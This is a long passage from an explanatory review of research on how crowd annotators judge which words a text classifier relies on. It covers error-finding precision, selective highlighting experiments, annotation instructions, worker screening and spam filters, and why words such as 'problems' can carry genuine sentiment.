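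Even 53.7% may be too low a baseline. The flagged words had a positive or negative direction, so most warnings presumably concerned tweets the model had labelled positive or negative. Half of the competition tweets were neutral, so such labels could easily be wrong. A classifier that called every tweet positive would have been wrong 65.8% of the time, almost the same as the precision at a threshold of 0.

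The study doesn't give the most useful comparison, which is the error rate among all 932 tweets that contained a flagged word. That rate would show how much the score adds to a simpler rule that warns about every such tweet. Precision rose with the threshold on both datasets, so the score probably adds something. But precision would probably have been much lower if the classifier had been right 90% of the time, because there would have been far fewer errors to find.

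The method also missed more than 97% of the classifier's errors. The classifier made roughly 11,080 mistakes on the competition tweets, and about 308 of the method's 455 warnings were correct. The other 19,700 tweets contained no flagged word, so they could not have triggered a warning at any threshold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having only 2,000 judged words largely limited them to measuring precision.

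### Comparison with the model's own confidence

Uncertainty sampling is a cheaper way to find likely errors because it requires no judgements about words. It picks the predictions to which the model gives the lowest probability. Liu and colleagues applied it to all 20,632 competition tweets and compared its precision with that of their own method.

| Number of warnings | Precision, erroneous score | Precision, uncertainty sampling |
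| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.0% | 71.0% |
| 200 | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| 400 | 69.8% | 69.2% |

Among the first 200 warnings from each method, the erroneous score found 161 errors and uncertainty sampling found 137, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By 400 warnings, the advantage had almost disappeared. The erroneous score also had few warnings left, since it produced only 455 in total. Uncertainty sampling had about 20,000 more tweets to choose from, and its precision had barely changed since the 200th warning.

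A better argument for word judgements is that they can expose confident mistakes. At a threshold of 0.4, the model had given a probability above 0.7 to about 40% of the wrong predictions the method found. Uncertainty sampling would have ranked those predictions very low.

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the prediction was correct. A BERT-based classifier confidently labelled an Amazon review as negative, relying on words such as "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers deleted some of those words, the label changed to positive, although the review still complained that the book was too slow. Their tool, TOKI, automates the check that Liu and colleagues paid workers to do, using numerical representations of word meaning to test whether the most influential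 words are related to the predicted class. TOKI matched human judgements of about 8,000 predictions far better than a rule based on the model's confidence did.

Another study from the same IBM laboratory, *Accountable Error Characterization* (Misra, Liu and Mahmud, 2021), predicted a model's errors without asking anyone about words. The researchers trained a sentiment model on movie reviews and ran it on tweets about airlines, where it was right 60% of the time. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the model's mistakes from features such as question words, names and emotion words. In a test set where about half the predictions were wrong, 83% of the 40 predictions this classifier rated most likely to be wrong were mistakes, compared with 75% for uncertainty sampling. In the top ten, uncertainty sampling found eight mistakes and the classifier found seven.

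These results aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the models and data differ. Misra and colleagues needed more than 7,000 labelled airline tweets to train their error detector, while Liu and colleagues needed labelled tweets from the new source only to check their results.

### Judging a word without its sentence

Having the crowd judge words without their sentences kept the cost low. With five workers per tweet, the same 10,000 judgements would have covered only 2,000 tweets, about a tenth of the competition set. But a worker who sees a word on its own has to know which meaning to judge.

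Liu and colleagues showed workers each word's first definition in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, reasoning that the first meaning is by design the most common. They took this approach from *Generating a Gold Standard for a Swedish Sentiment Lexicon*, by Rouces, Tahmasebi and colleagues. However, Rouces and colleagues were describing SALDO, a Swedish dictionary database, when they said the first meaning is the most common by design. They also estimated that writers intend a word's most common meaning only about 70% of the time.

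The order in which WordNet lists a word's meanings is not fully dependable. McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues explain in *Finding Predominant Word Senses in Untagged Text* that it comes from counts in a hand-labelled sample of 250,000 words from 1961 texts. Meanings that don't occur in the sample are listed in arbitrary order after those that do. In the version they examined, the first meaning of "tiger" was an audacious person, and that of "embryo" was a rudimentary plant. Always choosing the first meaning was right for 69% of the nouns in a standard test, including nouns that have only one meaning.

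A word's most common meaning also depends on the subject. When McCarthy and colleagues estimated the most common meaning of "tie" automatically, they got neckwear for general text, an affiliation for financial news and a draw for sports news. Similarly, the first definition of "star" is a celestial body, but popular news more often uses the word for a celebrity. A model might reasonably learn from tweets that "star" is a sign of praise, but workers who saw only the astronomical definition would probably wrongly flag it as spurious.

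For words missing from WordNet, the workers saw the top definition from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can submit definitions and vote on them. "Panera" was one of these words, and other brand names, which are among the words most likely to be spurious, are likely to be missing too. *Emo, Love, and God* (Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri, 2017) found that many Urban Dictionary entries express an opinion instead of explaining a meaning, and that this is more common for proper nouns. One entry defined "Bush" as "A disgrace to America". A worker who reads that definition might agree that the name is negative and mark a spurious word as genuine. The workers did reject "panera" as a sign of positive sentiment, even though its definition called the chain "clean" and "upscale".

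Having five workers per word doesn't solve this problem, because all five see the same definition and are likely to make the same mistake. Even a correct definition may not be enough, since a word like "unpredictable" is usually praise when it describes a plot but a complaint when it describes brakes.

In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) asked workers which emotions they associate with words. They also asked a multiple-choice question about each word's meaning, which tied the answer to a particular meaning and helped identify workers who didn't know the word. This was a better safeguard than the test questions in the IBM study, which could catch careless workers but not a careful worker who had the wrong meaning in mind. Developers could also show workers a few training sentences in which removing the word changes the prediction most. Workers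 would then see how people use "midterm" or "star", but they would have more to read for each word.

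## Readers critique the words a model highlights in a review

A reader who sees the whole review can tell which meaning of "star" or "skip" the writer intended. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed people full movie reviews, highlighted the words that most influenced a sentiment model, and asked whether each word should count. They used the answers to change the highlighting and left the classifier unchanged. They wanted to help people judge a review with advice from a model that is sometimes wrong.

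The researchers trained a BERT classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make enough mistakes for people to catch. It reached 85.2% accuracy, while the best models at the time approached 95%. The researchers used LIME to find the ten words with the highest attributions in each review. The interface coloured these words blue if they supported a positive label and red if they supported a negative one, with darker shades for stronger support.

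### Relevance, abnormality and changeability

People who explain something rarely list every cause. They select the ones that suit the listener, and Lai and colleagues wanted the highlighting to work the same way. They describe three possible goals for the selection, and what to select depends on the goal.

| Goal | What the explanation emphasises | Who might want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Factors the person considers important for the task | A consumer judging whether a review is favourable |
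| Abnormality | Factors the person finds surprising | An engineer looking for the cause of a model's mistakes |
| Changeability | Factors the person could change | A rejected loan applicant who could apply for credit less often |

For a sentiment model, relevance keeps "boring" and plays down "spielberg", while abnormality does the reverse. They suggest asking an engineer which features the model should *not* base its decisions on, and annotators searching for spurious words answer a similar question. But they tested only relevance, so their results show how well people's marks help a reader, not someone debugging the model.

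### From about 100 examples to a prediction for any word

Each participant who gave marks worked on ten reviews. The researchers chose the reviews with SP-LIME, a procedure from the original LIME paper that favours reviews whose influential words also matter in many other reviews. A critique group saw the ten highlighted words in each review and clicked "agree" or "disagree" for each one. A free-selection group read the same reviews without the model's explanation and wrote down the words they considered important.

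Ten reviews contain only a small part of the vocabulary, so the researchers trained another model, which they call a belief prediction model, to guess what the same person would think of other words:

1. Represent each word by its GloVe vector, a list of 100 numbers computed from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors.
2. Take the words the person accepted or wrote down as examples of relevant words.
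3. Draw an equal number of other words at random from the ten reviews as examples of irrelevant words.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w·v))), where *v* is the word's vector and the fitting procedure chooses *w* and *b*.
5. In each new review, grey out the highlighted words that this regression predicts to be irrelevant. Lai and colleagues call these words misaligned.

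The critique group had already said which words they rejected before the third step, but Lai and colleagues didn't use those answers as examples of irrelevant words because they proved unreliable. People tended to disagree with any word that pointed against the review's overall sentiment, even when its colour was right. In a favourable review that calls the opening boring, a reader might reject "boring" although the model correctly treats it as negative. A rejection may therefore mean only that the word doesn't support this review's label, and a developer who treats every rejected word as spurious will flag some genuine ones.

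Random sampling can also introduce errors, since the sample may include a word like "dull" as irrelevant if the reader overlooked it. GloVe gives each word a single vector, so the belief model treats "skip" the same way in every review and again loses the context that helped the reader. Lai and colleagues suggest using vectors that vary with context.

### Did greying out words help readers?

The first experiment divided 118 participants from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific into a critique group, a free-selection group and a control group that saw the original highlighting. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the model was wrong about half of them. *Over-reliance* was the share of the model's wrong predictions that a participant accepted.

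Neither accuracy (p = 0.09) nor over-reliance (p = 0.06) differed significantly between the groups, though the free-selection group tended to do worst on both. Mistakes clustered on two of the 20 reviews. Participants who had given marks reported a higher workload, mainly because they found the task more mentally demanding, but they also rated the AI more useful.

In the second experiment, 161 new participants gave no marks. Instead, the researchers took a majority vote of the marks from the first experiment's critique group and trained one belief model on the result for everybody. Some participants saw the same 20 reviews as before, and others saw a random selection in which the model was again wrong half the time. The table shows the results for the random selection.

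| | Original highlighting | Misaligned words greyed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers' accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model, all reviews | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true label, model wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true label, model right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

The improvement came from the reviews the model got wrong, where greying out words removed more of the support for the wrong label than for the right one, though most of the remaining highlighted words still supported the wrong label. Readers didn't simply become more suspicious of the model. Since it was right about half the reviews, we can infer from the figures that agreement with its *correct* predictions rose from 93.6% to 95.1%.

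The seven-point gain would be smaller in normal use, because the model would be wrong about 15% of the time instead of 50%. If readers behaved the same way, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

The gain may also not generalize. On the original 20 reviews, the same greying had no significant effect on accuracy, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reviews, which is plausible given the two that caused so many errors. Still, the only evidence for the gain is one comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

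Neither experiment included a group for whom the researchers greyed out words at random, so it's hard to tell whether the panel's judgement mattered or whether readers just did better with less colour on the page. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows why such a control is useful. It reanalysed an earlier study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and found that even randomly placed highlights reliably improved their decisions. In a sentiment study, by contrast, the explanations gave people little information they couldn't get from the text.

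Participants in the second experiment reported no extra workload, which suggests that giving the marks caused the extra workload in the first. They didn't find the AI more useful either, so Lai and colleagues infer that people in the first experiment had liked having a say in what it showed them.

### Why critique produced more and better marks

On the same ten reviews, members of the critique group accepted an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, while members of the free-selection group wrote down an average of 11.1, or about one new word per review. Saying yes or no to a listed word takes much less effort than finding words and typing them.

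The freely chosen words also skewed positive. The ten most common included "masterpiece", "good" and "amazing", but none that signal a negative review. The critique group's top ten included "annoying", "waste" and "worst", because the model had highlighted both positive and negative words and people only had to recognise them.

This affected the belief model. After the researchers added an equal number of random words, it had about 104 training examples in the critique condition but only about 22 in the free-selection condition, which is very few for a model with 100 inputs. With free selection, "best" and "like" were among the ten words it most often greyed out. In one glowing review of a singer, which the classifier had labelled negative, the free-selection version left "this" and "to" highlighted as negative words, while the version trained on critique greyed them out.

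Critique also suits the task better because it collects opinions on the words the classifier relies on, which are the words the belief model has to sort. Readers asked to list important words can only leave out a name like "spielberg", and they may have done so because they considered it irrelevant or because they didn't consider it at all.

Better input still did not produce a usable list of spurious words. The ten words most often greyed out in the critique condition were "this", "is", "movie", "no", "cast", "and", "story", "her", "not" and "bad". Most of these were reasonable to grey out. But "bad" plainly expresses sentiment, and a classifier without "no" and "not" would misread many reviews. The random sampling may be partly responsible, because words drawn at random from a review are mostly common ones, and "not" is used in many of the same places as they are.

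### What critique can miss

Readers can critique only the words the model highlights. If a review calls a film boring and dull and the model highlights only "boring", their critiques won't reveal that it missed "dull". That omission matters little when the goal is to find spurious words. A bigger problem is that readers are never asked about a spurious word ranked eleventh, or one that LIME wrongly ranks low.

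A ready-made list can also make people less thorough in looking for what it leaves out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) asked 18 clinicians to mark medical terms in patient notes. For some of them, software had already marked about three quarters of the terms. These clinicians found a median of 58% of the terms the software had left out, compared with 74% for clinicians who started from unmarked notes. Only three people worked without suggestions, but comparing each person with their own earlier work gave a similar result. Those who received suggestions found on average 12% fewer of these terms than before, while the others found 4% more. Yet all the clinicians who received suggestions believed the software had made the remaining terms easier to find.

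Seeing the model's words may also make people more willing to accept them. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues had people name the three most useful words for deciding whether an email was about hockey or baseball. With a weak model, 28% of the chosen words matched the model's top three when people could see the model's words, and 21% when they couldn't. With a strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%. In a larger experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a language model's suggested labels shifted their labels towards the model's. A reader might therefore accept "film" as a sign of sentiment partly because the model has highlighted it.

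Levy and colleagues propose having one annotator work without the suggestions, then having another use them to fill in what the first missed. For reviews, this would mean asking one group to select words freely and another to critique the model's highlights. A word that critics accept but nobody picks unprompted would be worth rechecking.

### When greying out a word conceals a fault

The made-up classifier from the first section puts a weight of +1.8 on "spielberg", so it labels "A boring film from Spielberg" as positive. With the name greyed out, the only coloured word is "boring", in red, and the reader can see that something is wrong. The classifier also labels "An enjoyable film from Spielberg" as positive. Here greying leaves only "enjoyable", in blue, so the prediction looks well founded, although the name supplies 1.8 of the total score of 3.0. Greying the name doesn't change its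 weight, so the model will still mislabel the next unfavourable review of a Spielberg film.

The cleaned-up explanation loses little for someone deciding whether to see a film, but a developer who sees only that version may conclude that the model ignores directors' names. Lai and colleagues greyed words out instead of removing the marks so that readers could still see which words had carried weight. A developer should look at these greyed words first. For debugging, Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the original explanation and adding highlights to it.

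In both experiments, people who saw the greyed version generally felt that they understood the model better, but this result deserves more suspicion than it received. The greyed version plays down words the model used, and the researchers asked only whether people felt they understood the model, without testing whether they could predict what it would do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that when language models explain their own answers, a convincing explanation can similarly hide what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, regard the pursuit of convincing explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

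Lai and colleagues reply that selection is meant to avoid overwhelming people, and that people should keep control over what they see. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants who tried explanations of fake-review detection suggested more selective highlighting, with notes on why particular words mattered.

### Giving feedback changes what people expect

Smith-Renner and colleagues ran an email study to test how explanations and feedback affect people's opinion of a model. They ran it once with a weak model, trained on 16 emails and 76.5% accurate, and once with a strong model, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate. Each run had 180 participants. Some participants saw the model's three most influential words and others did not. Within each group, some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and some supplied three better words.

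With the weak model, seeing the influential words made people more frustrated and less trusting. One participant complained that the model hadn't "highlighted the best words in many cases". Being able to give feedback made people less frustrated and more trusting, so the experience was worst for those who saw the poorly chosen words but couldn't give feedback. With the strong model, frustration was low in every group. But people who had to supply words without seeing the ones that influenced the model trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback.

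Giving feedback also raised participants' expectations of the model, especially when the feedback was about words. The researchers showed participants an email that the weak model had misclassified earlier and asked how it would classify it now. Although nobody had updated the model, 82% of those who had given feedback expected the right answer, compared with 53% of those who had given none. Some in the second group thought the model would learn from its mistakes without help.

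When the researchers applied the feedback after the study, the suggested words raised the weak model's average accuracy to 86.2%, and the corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. The strong model had less room to improve and reached 95.8% with the suggested words and 95.1% with the corrected labels. Seeing the model's words while giving feedback made a difference of less than 0.2 points.

More recent experiments found no such effect on trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, participants reviewed a classifier that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and displayed its five most influential words. The researchers had sabotaged it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. The groups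 did not differ significantly in trust, estimates of the model's accuracy or ratings of its words, either among 144 crowd workers or among 94 students.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study. All the participants saw the influential words, the model was right 80% of the time, and with about 30 to 50 people per group a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. (The researchers also report that feedback lowered trust in a separate task with images, but their own test of trust in that experiment was not significant.)

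The students' opinion of the model did change over time. They worked through three rounds of 15 passages, and the model's accuracy was 80% in every round. Yet in every group, their estimates of its accuracy were higher after the last round than after the first, even among those given no reason to expect an update. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant by the end, although the researchers had varied the order of the passages. One possible reason is that they gradually came to accept the model's way of reasoning. If annotators do the same, they may let through spurious words late in a session that they would have rejected at the start. A developer who asks them afterwards whether the model has improved may well be told that it has, even if nobody has retrained it.

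## How instructions, worker selection and spam filters change the marks

People gave very different answers about the same reviews when they critiqued a list of words than when they found the words themselves. The answers also depend on details that researchers often omit from their papers, such as which workers they hired and the exact instructions they gave. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, measured how much these details matter.

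They took 100 short movie-review excerpts from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and 100 multiple-choice questions that test common sense. For each text, three workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the correct answer and marked every word as important or unimportant for that answer.

### High approval ratings did not guarantee careful work

Mechanical Turk records what share of a worker's past tasks employers approved, and researchers often set a minimum. Chiang and Lee tried minimums of 80%, 90% and 95%. They warned workers in the instructions that they would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, about 17% of submissions on the common-sense questions were empty with the 80% minimum, compared with about 1.7% with the 95% minimum.

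All three groups produced some bad submissions that weren't empty. Some workers marked only the first word of a text, which was often "the" or "a". Others missed obvious words or seemed to mark words at random. Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, which is meant to reward reliably good work, also did consistently poor work.

Average working times were not much help in judging how careful the workers were either, because times varied widely within the less qualified 80% group. On the reviews, that group averaged 71 seconds per text and the 95% group averaged 30, but about a third of the 80% group took less than 30 seconds and another third took more than 90.

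Careless marks can do more than add false candidates. Random clicks can also hide a spurious word by making "spielberg" look relevant.

For their other experiments, Chiang and Lee picked workers by hand. They recruited people with an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks, gave them ten trial tasks, and kept those who took a reasonable time and consistently did valid work. Their results on instructions therefore come from unusually careful workers, and an ordinary crowd would probably vary more.

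### Asking what would happen without the word

These workers marked the same texts under seven different instructions. The table gives the results for the movie reviews. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "is".

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Stop words among the marked words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 17% |
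| Parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 24% |
| Parts critical for predicting the sentiment | 38% | 27% |
| Parts that support the sentiment, with examples of short marks | 36% | 24% |
| Parts that support the sentiment, with examples of long phrases | 45% | 28% |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence in the sentiment | 21% | 10% |

The first four instructions differ only in the vague terms they use, and Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern among them. The last one tells workers how to decide whether a word is important. It produced the shortest rationales and the best agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Showing workers examples changed how much they marked but did not make them agree more.

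The removal instruction has a drawback for finding spurious words. Take the made-up review "A boring, dull film from Spielberg". If either "boring" or "dull" is removed, a reader can still tell from the other that the review is negative. A worker who follows the instruction literally might mark only one of the two words, and the other would look irrelevant.

Changing the instructions also changed which explanation method appeared best. Chiang and Lee used five methods to compute attributions for a BERT classifier. They took each method's top words, as many as the workers had marked on average, and calculated κ between those words and each worker's marks. They kept the highest of the three workers' κ values for each review and averaged these over the reviews.

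| Method | Words that support | Removal | Examples of long phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Smooth gradient (averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Word removal | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients ranked first in agreement with people under two of the seven instructions and third under the other five, although the classifier was the same throughout. A developer who used this ranking to choose an attribution method could therefore choose differently after rewording one sentence of the instructions.

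On the common-sense questions, by contrast, workers agreed well under most of the seven instructions, and the gradient and smooth gradient methods ranked highest under all seven. The model answered only 48.5% of these questions correctly, so it may have done little sensible reasoning for its attributions to reflect.

### "Most important" words and "all" words

Sentiment researchers have given annotators quite different instructions. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked for "the most important words and phrases" that would give someone a reason to see the film or not, and told annotators they needn't mark everything. In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL words and phrases" that suggest the review is positive or negative.

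Consider the sentence "This has to be the worst movie I have seen", from a real review. An annotator looking for the most important words could stop at "worst", while one looking for all of them might mark "worst movie I have seen". Suppose that a classifier relies on "worst" and "movie":

| Words the annotator marks | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| worst | 1/2 | 1 |
| worst movie I have seen | 1 | 2/5 |

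With the first rationale, "movie" is a candidate spurious word. With the second, the classifier relies on no words that people reject, but it appears to miss more than half of the evidence.

The two instructions made little difference to what people marked. *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) compared them and four others by having 332 people label the same ten movie reviews. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instruction, and the differences were not significant. The researchers also counted how many of 18 participants marked each word, and these counts correlated at 0.91 or more between any two instructions.

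This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results, because they also found no clear pattern among vague instructions, and Sullivan and colleagues did not test the removal instruction.

The interface mattered much more. Most participants could drag the mouse across a phrase to mark it. When Sullivan and colleagues made people click each word instead, the median share of marked words fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It fell to 4.5% when they also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". The instruction, taken from Zaidan and colleagues, was otherwise the same for all three groups. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group marked each word of the example.

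| | worst | movie | I | have | seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words and phrases, dragging allowed | 18 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Words and phrases, clicking only | 18 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Words, clicking only | 18 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relevance of "movie" drops from 0.78 in the first group to 0.44 in the second and 0.17 in the third, so with a threshold of 0.5 it becomes a candidate spurious word once dragging is disabled. In the first group, exactly half the participants marked "seen", so a strict majority vote would omit it and leave the odd rationale "worst movie I have".

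Single-word marks are easier to compare with word attributions, but people who click single words favour adjectives. In the last group, they marked 22% of the adjectives and less than 7% of any other part of speech. They left nearly all the nouns unmarked, so an unmarked name is weak evidence that people consider it irrelevant.

One instruction was better suited to finding spurious words, as it told participants to select only words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. Some participants also had to mark words that pointed *against* the label they had chosen. The negative review with the "worst movie" sentence mentioned "Madsen fans", meaning fans of an actor. Seven of 18 people marked that phrase as a positive sign under a neutral instruction, as did seven of 18 under Zaidan and colleagues' instruction, but only two of 18 did under the instruction about other reviews. With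 so few people, the difference could be chance, but the results show that a fair number of people will accept an actor's name as evidence unless told otherwise.

Asking for words on both sides might also solve a problem Lai and colleagues had, where people rejected correctly coloured words because the words went against the review's overall sentiment. However, marking one side took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and marking both took 3.8 times as long.

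### Agreement on the label, disagreement on the words

Sullivan and colleagues' participants almost always agreed on whether a review was positive, but they agreed much less on which words made it so. Krippendorff's α, which resembles κ but works for any number of people, was close to 1 for the labels and about 0.3 for the words.

Some people mark more than others. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, two paid students followed the same guidelines with the same software, but the first marked 5.02 passages per review and the second marked 10.14. The second student's marks overlapped with 70% of the first's, while the first's overlapped with only 42% of the second's.

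These differences matter most in small panels. When Sullivan and colleagues drew three random participants per instruction instead of using all 18, the correlations between instructions fell to 0.56–0.65. Many studies use only three annotators per text, and a different three could have produced a noticeably different list of candidates.

The annotation procedure can raise α. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an α of 0.84 for 195 texts from SST-2, but its two annotators were checking words that a language model had already marked, so they would have agreed whenever both accepted its marks. The shortness of the texts may also have raised α.

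### What a majority vote does to minority readings

Some disagreement may reflect who the annotators are. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited six groups: Black, Latino and white annotators, each split into people below 36 and people above 37. One member of each group labelled each text and marked the words that supported their label. The researchers compared the marked words only in texts that all six people had labelled the same way, so that disagreements about labels would not affect the comparison.

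On 152 movie-review texts, the F1 overlap between pairs of groups ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Young Black annotators had the lowest overlap with the others, and the two white groups agreed most with each other. A second sentiment dataset showed a similar pattern, with values from 0.60 to 0.67.

These differences are hard to interpret because each group contributed only one person's marks per text. The study therefore can't show how well two people from the same group would have agreed, and individuals differ so much that they might not have agreed much more than people from different groups did. Jakobsen and colleagues also replaced people whose survey answers did not match the ethnicity in their recruitment profile, many of whom had signed up as Latino but described themselves as white in the survey. This made the groups more distinct than they are in real life.

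The researchers also compared the annotators' marks with attributions from 16 language models. On the sentiment datasets, the attributions generally matched the marks of older and white annotators best. A model could therefore look well or badly aligned depending on who marked the words.

Suppose one person in five recognises a slang word as praise and marks it, while everyone else ignores it. The word gets a majority in about 10% of random panels of three, but only 6% of panels of five. Adding annotators makes the vote a more reliable guide to what most people think, so the slang word is even more likely to become a candidate spurious word, although it is a genuine sign of praise to the people who use it.

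This is a problem for any study that acts on a majority, including the 2,000-word study, which required three matching answers out of five. A developer could instead record the share of workers who marked each word as relevant, and treat words with some support differently from words with none. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) provides some evidence that disputed words are useful: a hate-speech model benefited when the rationales included words that only some annotators had marked. But if one mark is enough to clear a word, one careless worker can clear "spielberg", so it becomes more important to remove careless workers first.

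### Why spam filters remove people who disagree

A common way to find careless workers is to look for unusual answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters of this type:

- **Average κ** compares each annotator with every other annotator and removes those who agree least.
- **CrowdTruth** also scores agreement, but it counts disagreement less on items that divide everyone.
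- **MACE** estimates how often each annotator gives the true answer, as opposed to following a habit such as always choosing "no".

They needed data in which the original researchers had kept the spammers' answers and identified the spammers by other means, such as attention checks. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two qualified. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered survey questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

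On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, average κ and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody, but they worked best when they removed only 2–4% of the annotators, or at most about five people. When more than about 5% were removed, the average answers moved further from those of the real annotators. The filters also tended to make the remaining answers less varied, and CrowdTruth had the largest effect.

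The filters fail because they treat disagreement as a sign of random clicking. Most of the real spammers answered much like everybody else. The spammers who stood out were less random than honest annotators, often giving nearly the same answer every time. If that answer is the most common one, the spammer agrees with many people and passes the filter, while an honest annotator with an unusual opinion gets a low score.

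Fleisig and colleagues studied labels and survey answers, but the same thing can happen with marked words. Imagine a review of 100 words, 12 of which the majority marks, and compare three annotators with that majority:

| Annotator | Words marked | Shared with the majority | Raw agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, typical view | 12 | 6 | 88% | 0.43 |
| Careful, unusual view | 12 | 2 | 80% | 0.05 |
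| Marks only the first word, "The" | 1 | 0 | 87% | −0.02 |

The lazy worker's raw agreement is almost as high as the typical worker's, because most words are unmarked anyway. The lazy worker's κ is clearly lower, but the careful worker with an unusual view has nearly the same κ as the lazy one. Any threshold set with some margin above the lazy worker's κ will therefore remove the careful worker too.

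Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other signals, such as working time, past approval rates and test questions with known answers. Chiang and Lee found the first two unreliable on their own. Test questions are safer if they cover only obvious cases, as in the 2,000-word study, because testing people on debatable words would again penalise them for disagreeing.

### Feedback that a model can't use

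An attentive worker can still give useless feedback. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to help train a model that used facts such as age, occupation and marital status to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. In active learning, the model selects the examples people label, usually those it predicts with the least confidence. Twelve participants also saw how much each fact had contributed to the prediction and could comment on it.

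Workers wrote 258 comments over 480 examples, and 44.96% of the comments were not valid feedback. Many of the invalid ones only expressed agreement or disagreement. Stricter screening would probably not have helped much, because all the workers had approval rates of at least 98% and the researchers had already excluded the one person who failed both attention checks.

Of the 142 valid comments, 81 asked for a different weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Another 28 asked the researchers to add or remove a feature, or reverse its direction. These requests are closer to what a developer needs to know about a spurious word. Each comment typically mentioned only one feature. A yes-or-no question about each word would avoid most empty comments but lose remarks about combinations of features, such as one participant's point that working hours matter less in farming.

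The explanations also influenced the labels. Participants who had done badly in the practice round were more likely to accept wrong predictions when the predictions came with an explanation. This result is tentative because each condition had 12 people.

The order of the examples could also bias feedback, for instance if early mistakes make people distrust a model for the rest of the session. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this on 713 people, using images instead of text. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, though there was no real model, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, the box was right 60% of the time for everyone, but most of the errors came in the first half for some people and in the second half for others.

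Feedback quality, measured by how much of the true face area the participant's box covered, was between 0.75 and 0.76 in every group. People who saw more errors early were slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. In the second experiment, participants did two sessions and believed the researchers had updated the model in between. Feedback quality in the second session was 0.78 whether the model had been better, worse or the same in the first session.

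This is reassuring, but order could have a larger effect on judgements about words, because whether "movie" helps to express an opinion is debatable, whereas a face has a definite location. Shuffling the reviews separately for each annotator takes almost no effort and keeps any such effect from always falling on the same words.

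## Testing whether a flagged word is spurious and whether the model uses it

Even careful annotators can flag words that need no repair. A flagged word may carry real information that the annotators overlooked, or the classifier may barely depend on it even if its attribution is high.

### Why "problems" can be a good sign

In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words whose learned sentiment looks wrong but helps the classifier predict correctly. They took one-star and five-star Amazon reviews from five product categories and trained a separate linear classifier for each category on 200,000 reviews. Every classifier reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews. Yet "problems" counted as positive, and in reviews of car products "fit" counted as negative, because buyers expect a car part to fit and rarely mention it unless it doesn't.

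Other words make sense once one sees the phrases they come from:

| Word | Direction learned | Phrases behind it | Phrases that point the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problems | positive | "no more problems" | "problems since" |
| minutes | positive | "5 minutes to install" | "broke within minutes" |
| star | negative | "one star" | "5 star" |
| money | negative | "waste of money" | "worth the money" |

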